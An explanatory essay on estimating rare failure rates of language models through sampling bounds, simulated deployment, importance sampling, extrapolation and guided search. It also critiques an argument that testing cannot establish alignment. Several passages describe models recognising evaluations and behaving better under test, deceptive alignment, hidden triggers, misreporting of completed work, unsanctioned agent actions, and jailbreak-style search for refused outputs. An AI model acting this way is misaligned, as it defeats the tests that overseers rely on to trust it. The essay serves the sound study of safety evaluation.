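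Broadwater also converts the failure rates into expected numbers of incidents, such as 19,504 per 100,000 queries for Gemma. These numbers apply only if the queries resemble the test prompts, most of which ask for something risky. An assistant that mostly helps with emails and homework would presumably fail much less often.

Repeated runs of the same prompts also count for less in the 3/n bound than the same number of runs on different prompts. If all 9,000 runs on 90 prompts had passed, the upper bound on the average failure probability for those prompts would be about 0.03 percent. But the tester would have sampled only 90 prompts from the full range of requests. If one prompt in 50 always failed, the tester would have a 16 percent chance of missing all the failing prompts, however often the others were repeated.

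A new prompt is therefore at least as useful as a repeat for estimating how often an assistant fails overall. Repeats help a developer find out whether failures come from a few prompts that usually fail or from many that rarely do. In the first case, it might be enough to block certain requests. In the second, a user could get a harmful answer just by asking again.

### When use differs from the tests

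The 3/n bound assumes that the tests come from the same mix of requests as real use. Suppose that a share q of the requests in use are of a kind that the tests never include. The tests then say nothing about this share, which might fail every time, so the limit on the overall failure probability becomes

(1 − q) × 3/n + q.

With 100,000 clean tests and q at 0.1 percent, the limit is 0.103 percent, or just over a million failures a day instead of 30,000. Running more tests of the same kind reduces only the first term, which is 0.003 percent here. The untested requests probably won't all fail, but the tests can't rule that out.

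Failures can also change the mix of requests. If a failure occurs 100 times a day by accident, a user may notice it and publish the prompt, and other people may then trigger it deliberately. Its probability would then be higher than one in 10 million, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Tests built from real conversations

A developer can reduce the mismatch by taking test prompts from actual use. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional evaluations already do this, but developers often select such prompts because they are difficult. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, instead sampled ordinary ChatGPT traffic at random:

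1. Take a recent conversation with an older model, stop at one of the user's messages, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, then have a language model count how often each known kind occurs.
4. After release, make the same count in real conversations with the new model and compare the two.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 types of misbehaviour before looking at the rates in deployment.

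The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. In 13 cases, the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next and both the method and OpenAI's set of difficult prompts gave a prediction. The method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts in only 7, little better than guessing. But the method had no overall advantage over assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 types of misbehavior, and it did no better mainly because many of the rates barely changed.

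The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model makes superficial use of web search by treating it as a calculator. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause was apparently that the test environment didn't match the real one closely enough. A larger sample from the same environment would have made the forecast more precise but still wrong. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

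Williams and colleagues argue that a representative sample reduces coverage to the simpler problems of running enough conversations and having a method sensitive enough to find misbehaviour in them. The 3/n bound uses the same reasoning. Before the GPT-5.4 comparison, they set about 0.003 percent as the lowest rate at which they could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour. At a billion requests a day, misbehaviour just below that rate could still occur almost 30,000 times a day.

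The sample also left out business accounts, the service for outside developers, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file. These uses are part of the untested share q, and failures in them may be more serious because the models often work with tools and private data.

Outside researchers don't have access to private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) tried the same method with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. They tested five OpenAI models on 19 types of misbehaviour. For three of the models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old. Of all the predictions, 95 percent were within a factor of 11.

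For the six types of misbehaviour most closely linked to agents, such as misreporting completed work, the method's errors were about 37 times as large as for the other types. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations, and about two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages. A collection like this contains few examples of a model working through a long task with tools, so it provides little evidence of how often such tasks go wrong.

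### Models that recognise tests

Even a realistic prompt can be a poor test if the model detects that it is being evaluated and behaves differently. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, reported that this evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in one experimental training run. Training can therefore make a model's test results less representative even if the tests stay the same.

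The effect on the failure-rate bound depends on how many tests the model recognises. Suppose it behaves perfectly when it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it would in use. If it recognises 20.6 percent of 100,000 tests, the other 79,400 still give a bound of 0.004 percent, compared with 0.003 percent for the full set. If it recognises 99.9 percent, only the other 100 tests count, and the bound rises to 3 percent.

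This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the unrecognised tests are otherwise typical of use. Tests of serious misbehaviour may be the easiest for a model to recognise, since they often involve contrived situations. In that case, the most important tests would lose their value first. Researchers also can't be sure of counting every recognised test, because a model can recognise a test without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

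Real conversations help here too. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected an evaluation far less often in the simulated conversations than in traditional evaluations, and about as often as in actual use. But real conversations cover only situations that already occur in use. A developer who wants to know what a model would do with new powers, such as access to a company's servers, still has to invent a scenario.

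### Rare states or untested situations

When a model misbehaves after passing its tests, the failure may be so rare that the tests missed it by chance, or it may be common in a situation that the tests didn't include. The failure rate in the situation where the model misbehaved can help to tell these apart.

In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with internet access on and classifiers off. Classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs. About 8 percent of runs were affected, and allowing for the small sample, the true rate in that setting was probably at least 4 percent. The behaviour was therefore not rare there, and 35 runs under the same conditions would have had about a 95 percent chance of revealing it at least once. But a tester who had kept internet access off could have run a million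 tests without learning how often it happened with access on. The rate also doesn't carry over to ordinary use, because the classifiers would normally be on.

Calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 is a similar case, though much less serious. It occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 answers, so a faithful sample of 100,000 would contain about 35 cases, enough for a test to find. The forecast was too low because the test environment differed from the real one.

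In July 2026, OpenAI described behaviour that a long-running model had shown in internal deployment. Without a failure rate, it is harder to choose between the two explanations, and for long tasks both can be true. Suppose each step of a task has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going wrong. A task of 100 steps then fails about 0.1 percent of the time, but a task of 10,000 steps fails about 9.5 percent of the time. A failure that is rare per step can therefore be common per task, and tests on short tasks would rarely reveal it. For such models, it makes sense for n in the 3/n bound to count whole tasks of realistic length rather than single answers.

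The cases with known rates suggest that untested situations are a more immediate problem than rare states, but these cases are a biased sample. A study with 122 runs has only about a 1 percent chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, so nearly all the failures such studies report will be common ones. Users may also encounter rarer failures every day without anyone recording how often.

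## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

The 3/n bound gives no indication of how far below it an assistant's true failure probability lies. A clean run of 65,000 tests looks the same whether the failure probability is one in 10 million or one in 10²⁰. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the task of telling such cases apart low probability estimation. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a yes/no test C of the output, the aim is to estimate

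Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for a random input x from D,

even when the whole test budget would probably never produce a single "yes".

### How a change in inputs can raise a tiny probability

Suppose a model fails only on messages that have six particular features at once, such as being very long, containing a table and mixing two languages. If each feature occurs in 10 percent of messages, independently of the others, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the model then gets a new group of users and each feature occurs in half of their messages, the failure probability rises to 0.5⁶, or one in 64, which is more than 15,000 times as high even though the model hasn't changed.

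An attacker who chooses the inputs can cause a much larger shift. Wu and Hilton also mention deceptive alignment, the hypothetical case where a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or in use, and behaves well only in training. They suggest testing for this with a distribution so broad that every input the model might receive in use has at least a tiny probability. A dangerous model might then have only a minute probability of causing a catastrophe, which the tester would need to distinguish from zero. The definition of a catastrophe would also have to be strict enough that a harmless model couldn't meet it by accident.

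### Importance sampling

The new group's messages also offer a cheap way to measure the original probability. A tester can draw inputs from a distribution that makes failures common, then correct for having made them too common. This is importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability of input x under the original distribution and q(x) is its probability under the new one, then

failure probability = the average of f(x) × p(x)/q(x) over inputs x drawn from q,

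where f(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. In the example, this works as follows:

1. Draw 6,400 messages from q, where each feature occurs half the time. About 100 of them have all six features, so the model fails on them.
2. Weight each failure. The six features occur together with probability 0.1⁶ under p and 0.5⁶ under q, so the weight is 0.2⁶, or 0.000064.
3. Add up the weights and divide by the number of messages. The result is 100 × 0.000064 / 6,400, or one in a million.

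This estimate would typically be within about 10 percent of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need 100 million messages for the same precision, and an ordinary sample of 6,400 messages would have only a 0.6 percent chance of including a failure.

But q has to make every important kind of failure common. Suppose the model also fails on a rare word that occurs in one message in 100,000 under both distributions. The true failure probability is then 11 in a million. A sample of 6,400 messages has a 94 percent chance of not containing the word. In that case, the tester would still estimate about one in a million and see no sign that anything was missing.

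### Two methods that search for inputs

In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the rare event is a small language model picking one particular next token. The model always picks the token with the highest score, or logit. Each prompt comes from one of eight distributions, with its tokens drawn independently. The distributions include hexadecimal characters, Python code that ends in a colon, Spanish text, and capital letters after "He screamed:". Two of the four methods use importance sampling and differ in how they choose q.

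Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the tokens independent but favours those that raise the target token's logit. At position i, it uses

qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) × e^(sᵢ(x)/T),

where sᵢ(x) is the average effect on the target's logit of putting token x at that position, and T controls how strongly the method favours helpful tokens. With T = 1, a token that raises the logit by 2 becomes 7.4 times as likely relative to a token with no effect. The program estimates these effects from gradients and updates them after each of 256 batches of 256 prompts.

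ITGIS can't take account of combinations, for example when the target wins only if the last two tokens of the prompt are the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can, because it weights each prompt as a whole by e^(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's logit. It finds such prompts by a random walk:

1. Start with a random prompt, pick one position, and use the gradient to propose a new token there.
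2. Accept or reject the change by a rule that makes the walk visit each prompt, in the long run, as often as q requires.
3. Repeat this many times, discard the first third of the steps, and compute the weighted average from the rest.

The proposals in step 1 come from a method that attackers can use to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Wu and Hilton point out that any such attack can become an importance sampling method, as long as the tester can calculate the weights.

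### Two methods that extrapolate

The other two methods don't need to find a prompt that produces the target token. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), which serves as a simple baseline, records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit on each of 65,536 ordinary prompts. It then fits a bell curve to these gaps and calculates how often the gap would close. If the average gap is 12 and the standard deviation is 2, the gap closes at six standard deviations, with a probability of about one in a billion. The result is very sensitive to the fit. If the standard deviation were 2.4 instead of 2, the probability would be nearly 300 times as high. (The experiments used a slightly different formula with fitted constants.)

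Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) recombines parts of different samples. In its last step, the model computes all the logits from a list of 512 numbers. QLD splits each prompt's list into two parts, a and b, that are uncorrelated across prompts, then pairs every a with every b.

As a simple example, suppose that a and b are single numbers and the model outputs the target token if their sum exceeds 10. Three prompts have a = 1, 2 and 5, and b = 6, 1 and 2. Their sums are 7, 3 and 7, so the model never outputs the target token. But pairing every a with every b gives nine sums, one of which exceeds 10 (5 + 6 = 11), so the estimated probability is one in nine. With 65,536 prompts there are about 4.3 billion pairs, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

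This works only if a and b are independent, not just uncorrelated, and contribute about equally to the rare event. If both conditions hold, QLD needs about 1/√p samples for an event with probability p, or 10,000 for an event that occurs once in 100 million samples. If the event depends on a alone, QLD has no advantage over ordinary sampling.

### How the four methods scored

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on models with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. To estimate the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³², or about 4.3 billion, random prompts from each distribution. For each distribution, they then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. These estimates are rough at the lower end, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times.

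Each method had a budget of roughly 65,536 runs. Ordinary sampling with that budget has less than a 1 percent chance of producing a 10⁻⁷ token at all. If p is the true probability and r the estimate, the score is

p/r − ln(p/r) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the rule punishes false reassurance more heavily. The last column of the table converts a second measure, the average squared error of the logarithm, into a factor.

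| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Typical error with 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | factor of 14 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | factor of 12 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | factor of 9 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | factor of 7 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | factor of 5 |

The search methods did best. ITGIS got worse as models grew, probably because larger models respond less to individual tokens and more to combinations. Results also varied greatly between distributions. In the four-layer model, MHIS scored 0.55 on one kind of prompt but 2.08 on hexadecimal strings, where a constant guess scored 2.48. QLD improved with more samples but levelled off before matching the search methods, which suggests that its two parts were not independent enough.

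These scores probably overstate how well all the methods would work in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A developer worried about a real failure would have no known probabilities to fit the formula to. The task was also much simpler than estimating the probability of a serious failure. It involved single tokens, which a filter can easily block, whereas serious failures are likely to involve long answers or a series of actions.

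### Why ARC continued with extrapolation

Search methods need to find an input that fails, which can be infeasible even when the probability of failure is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 seemingly random bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular output, but if we treat the output as random, its probability is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

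The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives a second reason, which is that a developer could train a model to lower its estimated failure probability. With a search method, this means finding failing inputs and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. A method that needs no failing inputs would allow a new kind of training. ARC also mentions that existing, more advanced search methods might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS, so search methods may lead by more than the table shows.

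### Matching random sampling without running the model

*Competing with sampling* describes a more specific goal that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted in 2025. ARC wants to estimate a network's average output from the structure of its weights, at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. If the output is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this average is the probability of failure.

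Knowing the structure of a failure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate its probability. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. A tester can estimate each probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸ samples. But if the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate, so the tester needs good evidence that the conditions are independent.

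ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that some estimator for each network design can achieve this, given a short formal explanation of the particular network's structure. In the time that sampling takes to run k inputs, the estimator should achieve

(estimate − true average)² ≤ variance of the output / k,

which is also the average squared error of sampling. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people. In this first form, the conjecture has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. The final version therefore adds a second, randomly chosen input and requires accurate estimates on average across its values.

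The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC defines only loosely. It must deduce its estimate from the network's structure instead of assuming that tested inputs are typical. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is zero, but the network returns 1 on all of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct its estimate for only those 100 inputs, which barely changes the average, because it has no structural basis for extending the result to other inputs. ARC hopes that if a mechanistic estimator can match sampling on every network, it will do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

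ARC has since achieved its goal for one class of untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) deals with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks of stacked layers, with random weights and inputs. The method calculates an approximate distribution for each layer without running the network. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and derives each layer's distribution from that of the layer before, using averages, variances and more complex statistics of the same kind.

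According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons across a wide range of computing budgets. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer to run because the researchers hadn't optimised the code. The advantage was even greater for rare events. With about as much arithmetic as it takes to sample N inputs, the method's error was sometimes below 30 percent for events with a probability of 1/(100N), which sampling would almost certainly miss.

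Training creates complex dependencies that this method ignores, so we can't yet use it to learn anything about a model in use. That use is still far off. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes sampling as a challenging baseline even for trained models with a few hundred parameters, and ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on a model with 432. ARC has also launched a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve its methods for random networks (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

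### Forecasting the worst of many queries

For large models in use, a developer can instead look at how the risk grows with the number of queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a query's elicitation probability, the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A developer who can measure this probability can learn about the risk even from a query that has never produced a failure.

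The method assumes that the highest elicitation probabilities follow a particular trend:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a small test set.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates them to the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
4. Extend the line to predict the highest score in a much larger set.

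Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of the highest p by the same fraction. Suppose that, among 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest p is 10⁻⁸ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved between the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 1,000. If it keeps halving, the highest p will be about 10⁻² among 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ among 100,000. A developer who saw no failures in the test set could then expect that, among 100,000 queries, at least one would fail about one time in ten.

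Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, partly justifies the straight line. But the forecast depends on very few points. If the highest p in this example had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, a line through the same two points would predict about 1 percent instead of 10 percent for 100,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries, which the researchers divided into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that represented real use. They ran the experiment on two Claude models and their base versions. In most experiments, they measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, because they could read it directly from the model's token probabilities. They could therefore measure very small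 probabilities, but the measurements didn't include harmful answers worded differently.

Of the forecasts, 72 percent were within a factor of 10 of the true highest probability. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. With 900 test queries and 90,000 in use, 86 percent were within a factor of 10. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

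These results apply when the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use, an assumption Jones and colleagues state. Pernice and Aranguri suggest in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the trend may reflect differences among the prompts in a dataset more than differences among a model's answers in a given situation.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

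Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often a model fails on one given prompt, with the help of a version of the model that fails more often. They used Qwen 3 4B and a copy from which someone had removed the internal direction that leads to refusals. At each token, they mixed the logits of the two models:

mixed logits = α × original + (1 − α) × less safe version.

Setting α = 1 gives the original model. As α approaches 1, harmful answers become rarer, and the logarithm of their rate falls roughly in a straight line. If the rate is 10 percent at α = 0.6, 1 percent at 0.7 and 0.1 percent at 0.8, a tester can extend the line to estimate a rate of one in 100,000 at α = 1, without having to observe anything rarer than one in a thousand.

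They tried this on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100, and used the predictions to identify those it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers. It also beat importance sampling, for which they cite a gain of 10 to 20 times from Angell and colleagues (2026). The test measured how well the method ranks requests, so it provides less evidence that the predicted rates are accurate. The straight line is only an observation. The method also needs a second model in which the failure is common, and removing refusals would probably not make a failure such as a subtle coding mistake much more common.

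### Rare completions of a single story

Dorman and colleagues adapted a technique that physicists use to simulate rare events in molecules. They applied it to TinyStories-8M, a model that writes children's stories, and mainly used the beginning of a story about a rhinoceros as the prompt. One rare event they studied was text that is too hard for children, according to a readability formula based on the length of words and sentences. Text that scores 1 suits a child of five or six, and text that scores 14 suits a university student.

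Their program, called transition path sampling, repeatedly edits one completion:

1. Cut the text at a random point and let the model write a new ending.
2. Calculate the new readability score. If it is higher, keep the new text.
3. If it is lower by d, keep the new text with probability e^(−bd), and otherwise return to the old one. Here b is the strength of the bias towards hard text.

With b = 0.5, for example, the program accepts a drop of 2 points 37 percent of the time. The model writes all the new text, so the text remains plausible for that model, but hard text becomes much more common. The researchers increased the bias in ten stages, ran a second series biased towards easy text, and combined all the samples with weights that cancel the bias, as in importance sampling.

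Ordinary sampling of 4.1 million completions produced few or no examples at the extremes. The biased runs generated about the same number of tokens and gave estimates for events orders of magnitude rarer.

Dorman and colleagues measured random variation by resampling their independent runs and recalculating the result 100 times. At the extremes, the relative uncertainty was much smaller than with ordinary sampling. To check whether the runs were long enough, they compared the full results with those from the first half of each run. Most estimates changed little, but some at the extremes changed by nearly 100 percent. The researchers conclude that those estimates are probably right only to within an order of magnitude, and that longer runs would help more than additional ones.

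In another run, the search found an unexpected kind of failure. Some of the texts that scored as hardest contained a name like "Trurururu" that went on for dozens of syllables. The readability formula counts long words as difficult, which raised the scores of these texts, and the model gave them a fairly high probability. Producing such names is a real fault, but a different one from writing at too high a level, and a tester could not tell from the estimated probability alone which fault it measured.

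A readability score can guide the search because it can rise gradually. Dorman and colleagues warn that a yes/no property such as "unsafe" doesn't work as a bias, and suggest a gradual substitute, such as the number of words that tend to occur in unsafe text. If the most dangerous answers contain few such words, the search will tend to miss them.

### Searching the likely answers to one prompt

Lin, Suri and colleagues argued in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (MLSys 2026) that finite sampling can never establish safety. In their example, a model repeatedly refuses a request for a toxic chemical, then gives instructions in answer 1,431. Refusals can't rule out such an answer, but the 3/n bound still limits how often such answers are likely to occur.

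Their alternative, the Jailbreak Oracle, addresses the narrower question of whether a harmful answer with at least a given likelihood exists for a particular model, prompt and rule for choosing tokens. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. With three choices per token and 200 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁵ paths, so the program uses a guided search to look for a harmful one. Lin and colleagues propose using the program to compare models, and rules for choosing tokens in the same model.

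The minimum likelihood makes the search much smaller. The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so at most 10,000 answers can each have a probability of at least one in 10,000. But any exact wording of a long answer is very unlikely. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 90 percent, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The minimum therefore has to be extremely low, or the search will miss harmful answers that are individually rare but common as a group. To prove that no harmful answer meets the minimum, the search must rule out every branch above it, and even then the result applies to just one prompt.

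### When rare failures have a different cause

Extrapolation assumes that the rarest cases continue the trend in the sample. Glitch tokens can violate this assumption. Suppose a model fails on every query that contains a certain token, which appears in one query in 50,000. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 98 percent chance of not containing the token. If the token is absent, the ten highest elicitation probabilities come from ordinary queries, and the fitted line describes only how risk varies among those. But 100,000 queries in deployment have an 86 percent chance of producing at least one failure from this token, however low the forecast was.

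Search methods can find failures that are missing from a sample, but they need some sign that they are getting closer to one. If a model fails only on one exact sequence of five tokens, and getting four of them right has no effect on its output, neither gradient search nor a random walk has such a sign. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ five-token sequences to try. A trigger deliberately hidden in a model can cause the same problem, because the model may behave normally on every input that lacks the trigger.

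Errors in these estimates are also hard to detect. Wu and Hilton could check theirs because they could run very small models billions of times, while the checks on larger models used about 100,000 queries per substance or 100,000 answers per prompt. If a large assistant had a failure probability of one in a trillion, checking an estimate of it this way would take trillions of runs. For failures that rare, a developer has to trust the method because it worked on more common failures, which may have different causes.

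## Arvan's argument that testing cannot establish alignment

Developers who can't prove that a model is safe have to infer its future behaviour from a limited number of observations. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that no such inference about a language model is reliable. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025), an opinion article in Scientific American, summarises his peer-reviewed paper in *AI & Society*. Both are about alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour conform to human values.

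### The argument step by step

1. Language models are enormously complex. A chessboard has only 64 squares, yet Arvan counts more possible chess moves than there are atoms in the universe, and ChatGPT is far more complex than chess.
2. People can give a model an unlimited number of prompts and put it in an unlimited number of situations. To know that it is aligned, researchers would need to know how it will behave in all of them.
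3. Tests reach only a tiny part of these situations, and some are too dangerous to test. No model has ever had power over humanity, for example, so researchers can only simulate this and hope that the results carry over.
4. Infinitely many rules fit any set of test results. A model that always tells the truth and a model that tells the truth until a certain date, then lies, give the same answers until that date.
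5. Researchers therefore can't know which rule a model has learned until it misbehaves. Tests can at best give an illusion of safety.

The journal paper goes further and concludes that misalignment remains vastly more probable than alignment however much evidence researchers collect. Arvan applies the same reasoning to interpretability research, which studies a network's internal workings, because it also relies on a finite number of observations. He thinks the only workable approach is to reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour through police, military and social practices, as societies do with people.

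### Checking the numbers

Arvan gives 10^40 legal chess moves and between 10^111 and 10^123 possible moves in total. The first figure is probably a count of legal positions, although common estimates are closer to 10^44. The larger figures fit the number of possible games, since 80 turns with about 30 options each give 30^80, or about 10^118. None of these figures can be a count of moves, because a move takes a piece from one square to another, so there are at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 of them, apart from the choice of a new piece when a pawn is promoted. The larger figures are also too large to be counts of positions, because each square is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, which allows at most 13^64, or about 10^71, arrangements.

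The mislabelling doesn't affect the argument, but chess is an awkward example for it, because it shows that we can know something about every possibility even when there are a huge number of them. For example, a bishop that starts on a white square stays on white squares in every possible game, and we can prove this without playing any of them.

The article also says that ChatGPT appears to have about 100 billion neurons and 1.75 trillion parameters. That would be fewer than 18 parameters per neuron, compared with about 28,000 in OPT-66B. At OPT-66B's ratio, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters would have about 63 million neurons.

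A model with a fixed vocabulary and context window has a finite number of possible prompts, not the "uncountably large" number Arvan describes. For OPT-66B, the number is 10^9,600. The number of functions a model can learn is also finite. If each of 1.75 trillion parameters is a 16-bit number, there are 2^(28 trillion) possible settings, and each setting determines one function. These numbers are still far too large for exhaustive testing, so step 3 holds. But any given network could compute almost none of the infinitely many rules in step 4.

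A model with fixed weights also has no clock, so it can start lying on a certain date only if its input contains the date or a clue to it. Every "until" rule therefore amounts to a failure on inputs that the tests left out. Arvan's example used 1 January 2026, which has passed without an AI gaining power over humanity, but the argument works equally well with any later date.

### Coverage and induction

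The argument combines two separate claims. The first, in steps 1 to 3, is about coverage, and whether it holds depends on the size of the network. It is true of language models, as the counts for OPT-66B show, but false of the ACAS Xu networks, where a verifier can check every input within a property's limits.

Step 4 is a version of the problem of induction, which applies to systems of any size. Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. If we justify it by its past success, our argument is circular because it relies on induction. *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* explains that the alternative, justifying one rule by a second and the second by a third, leads to an infinite regress.

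Arvan's paper draws on two later forms of the problem. In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if observed before a certain time and blue otherwise. Every emerald observed before that time is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims predict different colors for emeralds first observed later.

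The other comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the book as the most widely discussed commentary on Wittgenstein's remarks about rules. Kripke imagines somebody who has never added numbers as large as 57. Their past answers fit both ordinary addition and a rule that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke asks what makes it true that the person meant addition all along.

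The three-neuron layer from earlier raises the same problem if we know only its outputs for the four test inputs, because infinitely many functions would give those outputs. If we also know the weights, we can prove what the layer will output for inputs nobody has run, assuming the computer keeps working. Arvan argues that language models are too complex for such proofs, so researchers must rely on observations, which are consistent with many different rules.

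### The same argument applied to other things

If step 4 were enough to make a conclusion unreliable, our conclusions about gravity would be unreliable too, since everything anyone has observed about gravity also fits a law under which it stops next year. The same is true of bridges, vaccines and aircraft. It is also true of the remedy Arvan recommends, since all the evidence that police deter crime also fits a rule under which deterrence stops working tomorrow.

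*Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes Gerhard Schurz's defence of induction, which accepts that nobody can guarantee induction will succeed. Schurz considers a method that tracks how well all the available prediction methods have done and learns from their errors. In the long run, its average error per prediction is almost as low as that of whichever method turns out to be best. This is a good reason to learn from experience, but it is limited reassurance about rare disasters, because all the available methods may miss the same failure and a single catastrophic mistake hardly changes an average.

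Engineers can also establish reliability without testing every case. In 1994, a division error in Intel's Pentium processor led to a recall that cost the company $475 million. Two 64-bit numbers can form about 3 × 10^38 pairs, so trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years. Intel turned to formal verification instead. This example is a good reply to the claim that incomplete testing makes reliability impossible, but it doesn't show that tests alone are enough.

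### Counting rules and judging how likely they are

The claim that misalignment is always vastly more probable rests on the inference that, because there are many more misaligned rules than aligned ones, a model has almost certainly learned a misaligned one. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares arguments of this kind with a common creationist argument against evolution, which says that so few of a protein's possible sequences work that nature could not have found one at random. But training doesn't draw rules at random, just as natural selection doesn't draw sequences at random.

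Infinitely many rules can share a very small probability. Suppose a developer starts with a 50 percent chance that a model will never misbehave. The other 50 percent is spread over infinitely many bad rules, where rule k first misbehaves on request k and has a probability of

½ × 1/(k(k + 1)).

After n requests without a failure, infinitely many bad rules still fit the evidence, but their total probability has fallen to 1/(n + 2), which is about 0.1 percent after 1,000 requests. This result depends on the starting probabilities. A developer who put the whole 50 percent on rules that first misbehave after the millionth request would learn nothing from the first 1,000. The number of rules doesn't determine which starting probabilities are right, so we need evidence about what training tends to produce.

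The 3/n bound doesn't need starting probabilities and holds for any rule, however artificial. Infinitely many misaligned rules could still pass the tests, but they would probably have to fail rarely or in situations the tests left out. The bound relies on induction because it assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones.

### Whether training prefers simple rules

Another reply is that training favours simple rules, and "tell the truth" is simpler than "tell the truth until a certain date". A computer file can illustrate why training might favour simple rules. Suppose a program that follows some rule takes up 1 kilobyte of a 1-megabyte file, and the rest can be anything. The free space has 7,992,000 bits, so 2^7,992,000 files follow the rule. If adding an exception takes another 100 bits, the number of files that follow the rule with the exception is smaller by a factor of 2^100,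 or about 10^30.

There are a great many possible exceptions. But if no description of an exception is the beginning of another, a standard result called Kraft's inequality implies that all the exceptions together account for no more files than the plain rule does. If training picked a file at random from those that fit its examples, the artificial rules in step 4 would then be no more likely in total than the plain rule.

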